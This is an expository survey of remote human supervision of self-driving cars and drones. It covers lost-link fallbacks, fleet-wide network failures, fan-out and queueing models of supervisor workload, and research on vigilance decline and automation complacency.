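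Latency probably matters less for remote assistance because many requests come from cars that are stationary or moving slowly. If an image arrives 500 ms late, a car travelling at 30 mph is already 6.7 m ahead of where the image shows it. A stopped car is still in the same place, but other road users move, and a cyclist can cover 2 or 3 m in that time. The companies say their cars check every suggestion against current conditions and reject unsafe ones. Markey's report questions this because a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. The report raises the possibility that a slow link contributed, but offers no evidence.

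### When an aircraft loses its link

Bulusu, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), working at NASA, treated delay and loss separately when they modelled remotely piloted cargo aircraft in arrival traffic. They represented delay as the time before an aircraft began a manoeuvre, and loss as the probability that a message would not arrive. A pilot can allow for a known delay, but if the link is gone, the aircraft has to operate on its own.

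The crew therefore loads a lost-link plan before take-off and updates it during the flight. The details vary, but a typical plan works like this:

1. The flight computer expects regular messages from the ground. If none arrive for a set time, it declares the link lost.
2. The aircraft holds, by continuing on its course or circling, while it and the ground station try to reconnect.
3. Its transponder, which identifies it to air traffic control, switches to code 7400, the signal for a lost link. The pilot also phones the controllers to tell them where the aircraft will go next.
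4. If the link does not come back, the aircraft returns home, or flies to another chosen place, along a programmed route at a set height.
5. It lands automatically if it can. Otherwise it circles until a nearby crew can take control, or comes down at a site chosen in advance.

Controllers cannot redirect an uncrewed aircraft while its link is down, but they can keep other traffic away from it if it follows its programmed plan. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link over Maryland and failed to turn back as programmed. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault. In September 2009 the US Air Force shot down one of its own Reaper drones because it had stopped responding and was about to leave Afghan airspace.

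A plan can also be wrong for the situation. Hobbs's interviewee said the programmed route would have led into the ground. In the 2006 Arizona crash, the crew cut the ground transmission so that the Predator B would start its lost-link routine, which was to climb to 15,000 feet. But the engine was off, so the aircraft kept descending.

### When a car loses its link

A car has an easier fallback than an aircraft because it can stop. Kamtam and colleagues report that the British Standards Institution recommends that a self-driving car be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself if it loses its connection. Typically the car slows, looks for a place to pull over, stops there and waits for the link to return or for staff to arrive.

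According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's driverless trucks pull off the freeway if no remote assistant answers. Markey's office published this letter with those from the other companies. According to Waymo's letter, its cars can keep driving after losing contact until they find a suitable place to pull over. If a Motional car loses its connection while an assistant is helping, it moves to a safe position or makes a controlled stop.

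Tesla checks the quality of the connection before a car accepts remote driving commands. Its remote assistants can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph. A car at that speed can stop within a couple of metres of starting to brake, which helps if the link fails.

Pulling over is safe only if the car assesses its surroundings correctly. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, but its software misjudged the collision and began to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. The communication link did not cause the accident, but a car that has lost its link depends on the same kind of manoeuvre, with no remote assistant to stop it.

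A stopped car can also block traffic or an ambulance. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues note that a car in a minimal risk condition cannot resume its trip without outside help. If the outage continues, this help cannot come over the link, so the company has to send someone.

### Many machines on one network

Losing contact with one car is manageable if the supervisor's other cars stay connected. But the cars may share a mobile mast, a network operator, a company server or a control room, and a fault in any of these can disconnect many cars at once.

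Suppose one person supervises 20 cars, each disconnected 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more cars are disconnected at once is about one in 750,000. If all the failures come from one shared mast, all 20 cars are disconnected together 1% of the time. The average number disconnected is the same in both cases, so a company that plans its staffing around the average would miss the difference.

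In June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco over about 90 minutes after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages reported by Wired. Some stopped in crosswalks. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in the city's North Beach district, and the company said a large festival had overloaded the mobile network. A later blackout in the city also affected many robotaxis at once.

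Waymo has four assistance centres, two in the United States and two in the Philippines, and automatically reassigns work if one fails. Zoox also has more than one centre. Having several centres protects against a power cut or fire drill at one office, but it doesn't help cars whose local mast has failed. Those cars would need a second network that does not depend on the same masts or power supply.

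Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, also limits how many cars a person can watch by video. Kamtam and colleagues estimate that a remotely driven car must send 8 to 50 megabits per second, with the cameras alone taking about 8. They list typical 4G rates of only 3 to 8 megabits per second per user. Commands to the car need far less bandwidth but must arrive more reliably. Kamtam and colleagues cite reliability targets of 99.999% for commands and 99% for data from the car.

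A supervisor watching ten cars continuously would need about 80 megabits per second of video. A wired control room can receive that easily, but the cars have to send it over mobile masts they share with phone users. Ten cars spread across a city might have no trouble, but if a road closure brings them all to the same street, they compete for the same capacity when the supervisor most needs to see them. Kamtam and colleagues report that current networks could handle about ten remotely operated vehicles per square kilometre.

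A car usually sends several camera views at once, and *Adaptive Video Configuration and Bitrate Allocation for Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) proposes automatically adjusting their quality to the predicted bandwidth. A company could also send small, low-quality pictures from every car and full video only from the car that needs help. This would save bandwidth, but the supervisor would be less likely to notice a problem that the car had not detected.

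### What a hijacked link could expose

An attacker who can read the link may learn where vehicles are and view their camera feeds. In 2009 American officials acknowledged that insurgents in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to intercept unencrypted video from Predator drones. An attacker who can also alter messages could show a supervisor false images or send the machine false instructions. Supervising many machines from one place adds to the danger, because one stolen account might give access to a whole fleet.

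The harm false instructions could do depends on what the machine allows a remote person to do. Aurora says that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate its trucks remotely, so an intruder posing as an assistant could only make suggestions, which the truck can reject. An intruder with a Tesla assistant's powers could drive a car, though only at low speed if the car enforces its limits.

The companies' letters describe several defences. Waymo encrypts its messages, and its cars and support systems verify each other's identity. Waymo and Tesla require assistants to log in with a physical security device as well as a password or similar check, and Waymo gives each account only the tools its holder has qualified to use. May Mobility's system rejects expired commands. A similar rule could have saved the second Shadow drone, which crashed after receiving an engine-stop command meant for another aircraft.

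None of this prevents jamming, in which an attacker drowns out the radio signal. Jamming gives the attacker no control, but it could force every car in an area to stop.

### When a broken link looks like approval

If the link fails, a human on the loop cannot object to what the machine is about to do, and a badly designed machine could proceed as if the human had no objection. A machine with a human in the loop waits for approval instead.

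Designers can guard against this by having the control station send a regular signal and letting the machine proceed only while that signal keeps arriving. If the signal stopped during the ten-second countdown to crossing the centre line, the self-driving car behind the delivery truck would cancel the manoeuvre and stay where it was. Even with a working link, a delay of 250 ms each way would leave the supervisor only 9.5 seconds to respond. The signal also shows only that the link works, not that a supervisor is present.

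A remote veto protects people only if the machine can stay safe by itself for as long as the link may be slow or absent. A car parked at the roadside can wait for hours, but a car stopped on a railway crossing may have less than a minute. A hovering drone can wait until its battery runs low. A car moving at 30 mph covers 134 m in a ten-second outage, and its own software has to avoid every collision in that distance. If the software needs a person to prevent a crash during the outage, hiring more supervisors will not make the car safe.

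## How many systems one person can serve

One person can supervise several machines if each stays safe on its own until help arrives. The number depends on how often each machine needs attention, how long the person spends on it, and how long it can wait. Early estimates left out waiting time, and most later corrections have lowered them.

### Neglect time and interaction time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagine a user sending a simple robot towards a target through a field of trees and rocks. The user sets a compass direction, and the robot travels that way until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. If the user looks away, the robot makes good progress at first, but the longer it goes without attention, the more likely it is to be stuck. Olsen and Goodrich define neglect time as how long the robot can go without attention before its performance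 drops below a minimum acceptable level, and interaction time as how long the user needs to bring it back up.

Each robot then takes up a certain share of the user's time, which Olsen and Goodrich call its attention demand:

attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

If each robot takes up a tenth of the user's time, the user can serve ten of them. Fan-out, the estimated maximum number of robots, is therefore one divided by the attention demand:

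fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot can run alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. Its fan-out is 10/1 + 1 = 11. One supervisor can attend to 11 robots in a fixed order, spending a minute on each, and return to the first just as its 10 minutes run out. The "+ 1" is the robot the supervisor is helping while the other ten run alone.

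A driver can look away from an ordinary car only for a moment, so its neglect time is close to zero and its fan-out is about one. At the other extreme, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* mentions factory robots that run for days or months after a day of setup. Their version of the formula counts only the robots doing useful work. If the delivery robot must stand still while the person helps it, the person is responsible for 11 robots but only ten are working at any moment.

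A high fan-out is not always a good sign. Halving a robot's speed raises its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but no more work gets done. A cleverer robot can also have a lower fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that can reason by itself for a long time but accepts instructions only in formal logic, which would take the user so long to write that the gain disappears. Fan-out also depends on the surroundings. More obstacles mean shorter neglect times, so a figure from quiet suburban streets does not apply to a crowded city centre.

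Neglect time also does not show how performance declines. One robot may work perfectly for 10 minutes and then stop, while another gets steadily worse over the same 10 minutes. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) therefore proposes also measuring a robot's average performance while it is neglected. It adds separate measures of how well the person divides attention between robots, such as how long they take to decide which robot to help next.

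Interaction time is harder to measure because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. Checking takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ more. An interaction time measured with two robots is therefore too short to use for ten. If interaction time rose from 1 minute to 1.5 minutes in the delivery example, the fan-out would fall from 11 to between seven and eight.

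A more direct test is to keep adding robots until another one no longer improves the result. This is slow, since each fleet size needs many trials and a realistic task can take hours. Olsen and Wood instead gave users more simulated robots than they could manage and counted how many were active on average. Both methods can underestimate how many robots a person can manage if the task has too little work, such as when there are only two targets to find and a third robot doesn't help.

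### Adding the time machines spend waiting

Robots rarely ask for help in a fixed order, so some have to queue for the person. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that a drone also waits if the person has not noticed that it needs help. They added both kinds of waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

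If each delivery robot waits 1 minute before the person starts helping it, the fan-out falls from 11 to 10/(1 + 1) + 1 = 6.

Six robots would take up only half of the person's time, because each robot now has a 12-minute cycle and the person spends 1 minute of it helping that robot. The revised formula effectively limits how many robots are in trouble at once. Each robot spends 2 of every 12 minutes waiting for help or receiving it, so with six robots, an average of one is in trouble at any moment. With 11 robots and the same waits, the average would be nearly two.

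How strict the limit should be depends on what happens while a machine waits for help. For robots surveying an area, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reached a more optimistic result than Cummings and Mitchell. The largest workable team was always at least as large as the original fan-out estimate, and its size also depended on how much the neglect and interaction times varied and on the order in which the person helped the robots. Adding survey robots can still be worthwhile when some have to wait, because waiting only reduces the ground they cover. The stricter limit is more appropriate for robotaxis, since one that is waiting may be blocking an ambulance.

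### An experiment with four drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulation in which twelve people each supervised four drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. Nine were reserve officer trainees or active-duty officers, and nine had piloting experience, but none had operated military drones in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. They also had to answer questions from a simulated commander.

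The participants were divided into four groups of three, and each group had a different level of automation:

| Level | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed each drone's schedule in a table |
| Passive | Showed the schedules as coloured timelines |
| Active | Also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes |
| Superactive | Showed the timelines, and armed and fired weapons by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds |

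Drones in difficulty waited a mean of 81.5 seconds between the participant selecting them and sending a solution. They waited a mean of 35.0 seconds in the queue while the participant helped another drone, and a mean of 263.7 seconds when the participant had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The drop was smallest at the superactive level, where the operator was on the loop for weapons and the computer armed and fired them unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Even at that level, the operator still had to notice when a drone needed a new route.

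More advice did not always help. Participants at the active level kept trying to perfect the schedule, even though following the computer's suggestion for one conflict sometimes created another. Meanwhile they missed other problems, and long queues built up late in the session. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these participants were not effectively controlling even the four drones they had.

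With only three people at each level, one unusual participant could have changed a group's result considerably. The time problems waited unnoticed varied widely (standard deviation 239.7 seconds) and did not differ significantly between the four levels overall. The software counted a problem as unnoticed if the participant was not acting on it or doing any other task, so it could have counted someone who was thinking without touching the mouse as unaware.

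The experiment also did not test the predicted limits, because every participant supervised four drones. The simulation compressed a mission of several hours into 30 minutes, so the waits in seconds may not apply to real missions. The most useful finding is that a formula based only on neglect time and interaction time can miss most of the delay. Cummings and Mitchell describe even their revised formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction of how many drones a person can control.

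### How long people think a machine can be left alone

People often return to a robot before it needs them. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress unaided. Real users left the robots alone for much less time. Videos showed users redirecting robots that had not yet reached a dead end, and setting nearby goals because they did not trust the robots to get past obstacles.

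In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) built a new model around this difference. They replaced neglect time with both how long a robot can run by itself and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the person's estimate becomes less accurate.

The older formulas give a rough idea of how much misjudged trust reduces fan-out. Suppose the delivery robot can still run alone for 10 minutes, but a cautious person returns to it every 4 minutes. The fan-out is then 4/1 + 1 = 5 instead of 11. An overconfident person who returns only after 15 minutes leaves the robot waiting for 5 minutes each time. Cummings and Mitchell's formula then gives 10/(1 + 5) + 1, or fewer than three robots. A better robot therefore may not let one person supervise more robots until supervisors have learned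 how far to trust it.

In Perkins and colleagues' validation study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports a second study, with a different task, in which the new model again did better. The new model's estimates also stayed within a fixed limit after the researchers corrected for measurement error, while the older models' estimates had no upper limit.

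*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extended the model to commands that direct a whole group of machines. Group commands are necessary for large numbers of machines, but they make it harder for the person to see what an individual machine is doing and to direct it. Field studies cited in *GURU* (2026) suggest another drawback, since one person supervised 100 robots but their workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. The new model looks like an improvement, but Perkins helped develop it and ran the dissertation's three experiments, so tests by other researchers would strengthen the case for it.

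### How busy a supervisor can be

A limit can also be based on utilisation, the share of working time in which a supervisor is busy with a task. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies, including one that Cummings co-wrote, in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. They call utilisation a crude measure because it does not distinguish between kinds of interaction. Busy time should include perceiving and thinking, which are hard to record, so two researchers could get different percentages for the same person.

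Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, helps explain why supervisors need spare time. It is a popular way to model one operator with many vehicles, according to Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*. Suppose requests arrive independently at random, and the person answers them in order. Most requests take little time, but a few take much longer (in technical terms, their durations follow an exponential distribution). If ρ is the person's utilisation, then:

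mean wait = mean service time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The table below applies this to a remote assistant who takes 30 seconds per request on average. The number of cars is based on each car requesting help once an hour.

| Utilisation | Cars | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 s | 2% |
| 70% | 84 | 70 s | 12% |
| 90% | 108 | 270 s | 49% |

The first 24 extra cars add 40 seconds to the mean wait, and the next 24 add 200 seconds. The wait does not jump suddenly at 70% utilisation, so queueing theory does not support a universal limit there. A company would do better to start from the longest time its cars can safely wait and calculate the utilisation from that. The mean alone is a poor guide, since even at 70% about one request in nine waits more than 3 minutes.

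The number of cars one assistant can serve also depends heavily on how often they request help. If each car made a request every 10 minutes instead of every hour, one assistant at 70% utilisation could serve only 14 cars. Readers can therefore infer little about workload from a supervision ratio unless the company also publishes how often its cars need help and how long each request takes.

The same approach shows why the original fan-out formula is too optimistic even for a perfectly attentive person. If the 11 delivery robots ran for an average of 10 minutes before needing an average of 1 minute of help, and both times varied randomly, several robots would sometimes need help at once and at other times none would. The person would be busy 84% of the time, and a robot would wait just over 2 minutes for help on average. With six robots, the average wait would be 38 seconds.

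The standard calculation assumes that a person works at the same speed however busy they are. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (Gupta and Srivastava, 2022) instead assumes that people are fastest at a moderate mental load and slow down when they are bored or overwhelmed. This follows the Yerkes-Dodson law, an idea from psychology that performance peaks at a moderate level of arousal. In the paper's model, the operator can handle a task with more or less care, skip it, or rest, and the best choice depends on both the length of the queue and the operator's mental state. Handling every task as carefully as possible is not always best, because it tires the operator and delays the tasks behind it.

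A modest slowdown can make waits much longer. If an assistant at 70% utilisation takes 40 seconds per request instead of 30, and requests keep arriving at the same rate, utilisation rises to 93% and the mean wait goes from 70 seconds to more than 9 minutes. The growing queue may then slow the assistant down further. Gupta and Srivastava assumed the shape of their speed curve rather than measuring it, so the point at which a growing queue starts to slow real supervisors down remains uncertain.

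Working faster can shorten the queue, but it leads to more mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues model a choice between two answers as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. For an unbiased person who has to answer after t seconds, the model gives:

probability of a correct answer = Φ(k√t)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and k is larger when the evidence is clearer. If a person is right 84% of the time after 10 seconds, the model predicts about 76% after 5 seconds and 98% after 40 seconds. An assistant who halves the time spent on each request might clear the queue, but would make about 50% more mistakes.

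### Sharing supervisors

A company can shorten waits without hiring anyone by letting its assistants share all the cars. Suppose ten assistants each have their own fleet and are busy 90% of the time. If each request takes 30 seconds to handle, a car waits 270 seconds on average. If any of the ten can answer any car, the mean wait falls to about 20 seconds, with each assistant still busy 90% of the time.

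The improvement comes from matching idle assistants with waiting cars. With separate fleets, one assistant may have five cars waiting while another is idle. With a shared queue, a car waits only if all ten assistants are busy, which happens for about two-thirds of requests. An assistant then becomes free every 3 seconds on average. Robotaxi companies are large enough to benefit. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reports that one company has 70 remote operators working at any time.

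Pooling may also make each request take longer, because a pooled assistant may have to find out about a blocked street or faulty sensor that someone who regularly supervises the same cars might already know about. In the ten-person example, 3 extra seconds per request would raise utilisation from 90% to 99% and the mean wait to more than 5 minutes, longer than with separate fleets. Pooling works best for a team with spare capacity, since the same 3 seconds would matter much less if the team were busy only 70% of the time.

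### When many machines need help at once

All of these calculations assume that one machine's request does not make another's more likely. A road closure, a storm or a power cut such as the San Francisco blackout breaks this assumption, as do the shared network faults described earlier. *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, by Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, describes a NASA simulation of drone deliveries in which each pilot supervised 12 drones. A single airspace closure blocked the routes of two or four of them at once. Using the number of blocked drones and the time pilots took to send the first new route, a computer model predicted whether a pilot's rating of effort would be high or low with 76% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

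Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested simultaneous requests more directly by having 23 people guide simulated self-driving cars through roadworks. Between one and four cars requested help at the same time, and the participant had two minutes to get them all through. The average workload rating rose from 5.50 out of 20 with one car to 9.54 with four. Participants also missed more requests and left cars unattended for longer.

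Participants gave instructions by choosing between paths that the car suggested, placing points on a map, or drawing a path with the mouse. At the standard zoom level, getting a car through took at least three inputs when choosing paths, seven when placing points and ten when drawing. Choosing paths led to the lowest workload and the shortest periods of neglect, while drawing led to far more missed requests when there were four cars. Shortening each interaction can therefore help most when several cars need help at once.

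Colley and colleagues stopped at four cars because four had proved very demanding in pilot tests. Their participants were aged 18 to 28 and had no experience of remote control, so trained staff might manage more. But the simulation had no network delay, and the cars avoided collisions by themselves.

A team of assistants faces a growing backlog when requests arrive faster than it can handle them. Ten assistants who take 30 seconds per request can clear 20 requests a minute. On a normal day they might receive 18 a minute, which keeps them busy 90% of the time. If a road closure or blackout raises this to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are in the queue, and a new request has to wait ten minutes. Changing the order in which requests are handled can't prevent this backlog, but it can put the most dangerous cases first.

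Recovery would also be slow. If requests then returned to 18 a minute, the assistants could handle only two extra requests a minute, so the backlog would take 100 minutes to clear. A team that was normally busy 50% of the time, with ten requests a minute, would clear the same backlog in 20 minutes. Capacity that goes unused on an ordinary day therefore shortens the recovery from an emergency.

A real fleet has a limited number of cars, and a car that is already waiting does not usually make another request. Suppose 200 cars each run for five minutes on average before needing help. They make 40 requests a minute at first, but fewer as more of them stop. The rate levels off at 20 a minute, when about 100 cars are running, ten are receiving help and 90 are waiting. The queue then stops growing, but only because half the fleet is out of service, and a new request waits about four and a half minutes.

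In the short term, this effect does little to reduce a large fleet's backlog. If 2,000 cars each ran for 50 minutes between requests, they would also start by making 40 requests a minute, but 200 stopped cars would be only a tenth of the fleet. The backlog after ten minutes would be nearly as long as with an unlimited fleet. Stopped cars could also block the road and cause the cars behind them to ask for help, so the backlog would grow faster.

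A company that advertises one person per 60 cars might have no difficulty on an average day, yet leave some cars stopped for almost 30 minutes if a shared failure makes all 60 request help at once. If each request takes exactly 30 seconds, one assistant needs half an hour to clear them all. Ten assistants clear them in six rounds, and the last cars wait two and a half minutes for their turn.

Some systems send several requests at once by design. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies a proposed method called look-ahead assistance. When a car expects difficulty ahead, a computer simulates several ways the scene could develop and sends each one to a different remote assistant. The car then uses the answer for the scenario that matches what happens. Sending out more scenarios covers more possibilities, and sending the same scenario to several people can catch mistakes,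 but both require more assistants for each car at the same time.

A centre needs more staff when requests arrive in batches, even if the total amount of work stays the same. Suppose a centre has enough work to occupy nine assistants on average. If requests arrive singly and at random, the number of assistants needed has a standard deviation of three. If they arrive in batches of ten, with a tenth as many arrivals, the standard deviation is about seven. To cover the average plus two standard deviations, the centre would need 15 assistants for single requests and 23 for batches.

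For very large batches, Daw and colleagues showed that the backlog between arrivals follows a simple rule:

rate of decline = μ × min(x, c)

Here x is the number of unfinished tasks and c is the number of assistants, both divided by the typical batch size, and μ is the rate at which one assistant completes tasks. While there are more tasks than assistants, every assistant is busy and the backlog falls at a constant rate. Once there are fewer, some assistants are idle and the backlog falls more and more slowly. The centre can then choose c so that the chance of having more tasks than assistants stays below a target.

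Daw and colleagues concluded that supervising cars from remote centres would take far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. Their staffing calculations allow for large batches of requests but assume that the batches arrive independently of one another. If a blackout made hundreds of cars send batches at the same time, a centre would need more assistants than calculated.

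## Attention during long periods when little happens

Fan-out and queueing calculations mostly deal with machines that send requests for help. A machine that classifies its situation incorrectly sends no request, so the supervisor has to notice the problem unaided, perhaps after hours in which nothing has gone wrong. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, even though each session lasted only 30 minutes. Real shifts last much longer, and psychologists have known since the 1940s that people get worse at detecting rare events during a long watch.

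### Mackworth's clock

The Royal Air Force suspected that its radar operators missed more signals as a watch went on, and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a blank clock face. A pointer moved around it one small step per second and occasionally jumped two steps at once. The watcher had to press a key after each double step. The double steps occurred 12 times every half-hour, between 45 seconds and ten minutes apart, and the watch lasted two hours.

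People missed about 15% of the double steps even in the first half-hour, and about 25% in the second. After that their performance declined only slowly.

Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on it and describes two other early experiments in which detection fell from around 70% to just over 50% within 80 to 120 minutes. People also respond more slowly to the signals they detect. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

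### Hits, false alarms and the response criterion

A watcher may detect fewer signals because they have become harder to tell apart from normal events, or because the watcher has become more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Suppose a supervisor watches video from self-driving cars and presses a stop button when a car seems about to do something dangerous. Pressing it for a real danger is a hit, failing to press it for a real danger is a miss, and pressing it when the car was fine is a false alarm.

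The theory assumes that every scene gives the supervisor some impression of danger. Dangerous scenes give a stronger impression on average, but some safe scenes look worse than some dangerous ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, describes how strong the impression must be before the supervisor presses the button. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

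d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive one means the supervisor is reluctant to press the button. The table shows what happens if either quantity changes.

| Supervisor | d′ | c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the watch | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| With a stricter criterion | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
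| With lower sensitivity | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |

Supervisors catch fewer dangers when they become more reluctant to intervene (a stricter criterion) or less able to tell dangerous scenes from safe ones (lower sensitivity). False alarms fall in the first case and rise in the second. A company could reduce reluctance by not penalising supervisors for needless stops, but this would not help them tell the scenes apart.

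When dangerous scenes are rare, supervisors have a reason to use a stricter criterion for stopping a car. If one scene in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 scenes include 100 dangerous ones. The supervisor in the first row would catch 84 of them but stop a car needlessly almost 16,000 times. With the stricter criterion, the supervisor would catch 50 and make only about 2,300 needless stops.

The best criterion depends on what the two kinds of error cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, the supervisor should press the button when the impression is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous scene as from a safe one:

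β = (safe scenes / dangerous scenes) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If one scene in 1,000 is dangerous, a neutral criterion (β = 1) is best only when a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be reasonable if a miss could kill someone and a false alarm only delays a passenger. But the supervisor deals with false alarms every day and may never see a crash, so their criterion could easily become too strict.

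Experiments confirm that people report less when signals are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 study by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When that share was lower, people had fewer hits and fewer false alarms. They also became somewhat more reluctant to report a larger disc as the session went on, especially when signals were rare, but their ability to tell the discs apart stayed the same.

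Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and proposed that part of the vigilance decrement is learning. People begin by expecting more signals than there are, and gradually reduce their reports to match the true number. A supervisor who trains on a simulator full of emergencies and then moves to a quiet control room might go through the same adjustment.

### Why watchers get worse

Psychologists still disagree about how much of the decline comes from a stricter criterion. In 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, concluded from the experiments done by then that the criterion consistently became stricter and often accounted for the whole decline. When sensitivity fell significantly, the drop was about 20%.

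Resource theory holds instead that watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than it recovers. People do tend to rate vigilance tasks as mentally demanding, although the tasks look easy. The theory also predicts that sensitivity will fall more during harder tasks. In an experiment Parasuraman published in 1979, people listened to sounds for 45 minutes. Their sensitivity fell when the sounds came every two seconds and they had to compare each one with their memory of the normal sound. It did not fall when the sounds came every four seconds, or when the signal was a tone within a burst of noise.

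See and colleagues found a more widespread loss of sensitivity in a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies. The loss appeared in the great majority of the 138 experimental conditions, with an average effect size of 0.73. When people had to judge changes in a sight or sound from memory, the predicted effect rose from nearly zero at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest.

In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged results showing that sensitivity falls over time. People make so few false alarms in most vigilance tasks that the rate can hardly fall any further. If they then become stricter about reporting a target, only the hits fall, and the calculation wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. To test this, the researchers had people look for the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. Some people also saw the names of other animals, which caused more false alarms. When the researchers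 compared responses to only these two kinds of animal names, the criterion became stricter over time but sensitivity did not fall.

Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that Thomson's argument had theoretical and methodological problems, and Klein and Feltmate agree that it ignored much of the earlier research. But a large later experiment by Luna and colleagues supports part of Thomson's argument, because only participants who started with very few false alarms showed a loss of sensitivity. Some of the older evidence for resource theory may therefore result from how researchers measured sensitivity.

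According to underload theories, watchers have too little to do, so their minds wander or they respond without thinking. This can explain why a telephone call restored performance in Mackworth's experiment, since a call gives people something new to think about without giving them a rest. The theories also predict lapses, in which a person misses even an obvious signal. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani tested for lapses by varying signal strength, because a strict but attentive watcher should still report the strongest signals. They found more lapses late in the session, as well as lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. When other researchers applied the same method to Luna's data, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity.

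In 2011 Ariga and Lleras reported that briefly switching to another task twice during a watch prevented the decline in attention, which they attributed to people renewing their goal, but Helton and Russell did not find the same benefit in a similar experiment in 2012. The decline may not be limited to humans. In a comparison that Klein and Feltmate cite, jumping spiders' detection rate fell from about 57% to 40% over roughly 12 minutes, while humans' fell from about 80% to 70%.

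Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single theory explains the vigilance decrement and that several causes often operate at once. For remote supervisors, lapses of attention are probably the most serious cause. A company can use its policies to make supervisors more willing to respond to possible hazards, and it can make hazards easier to see on the screen, but neither change helps while the supervisor is looking at or thinking about something else.

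### Automation that usually works

Mackworth's watchers only had to watch, but supervisors of automated systems usually have other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this situation in 1993 using a simulated flight task. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to step in when the automation missed a fault. The automation's reliability was constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

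After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this automation-induced complacency. Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on competing tasks as well as on trust, and a supervisor of many machines always has competing tasks.

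The automation in that experiment failed repeatedly, so participants could learn that it was fallible. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested people with only one failure per session. People were less likely to detect the failure when it came near the end of the session than when it came near the beginning. Their test is closer to the job of a robotaxi supervisor, who may have no earlier failure to learn from.

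Supervisors can be right to check reliable automation less often. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should call people complacent only if they check less often than an ideal observer would. An ideal observer watching several systems would spend less time on the reliable ones and would therefore miss some of their failures. On this view, a supervisor who misses a failure was not necessarily careless, since a company may have given them more machines than anyone could check often enough.

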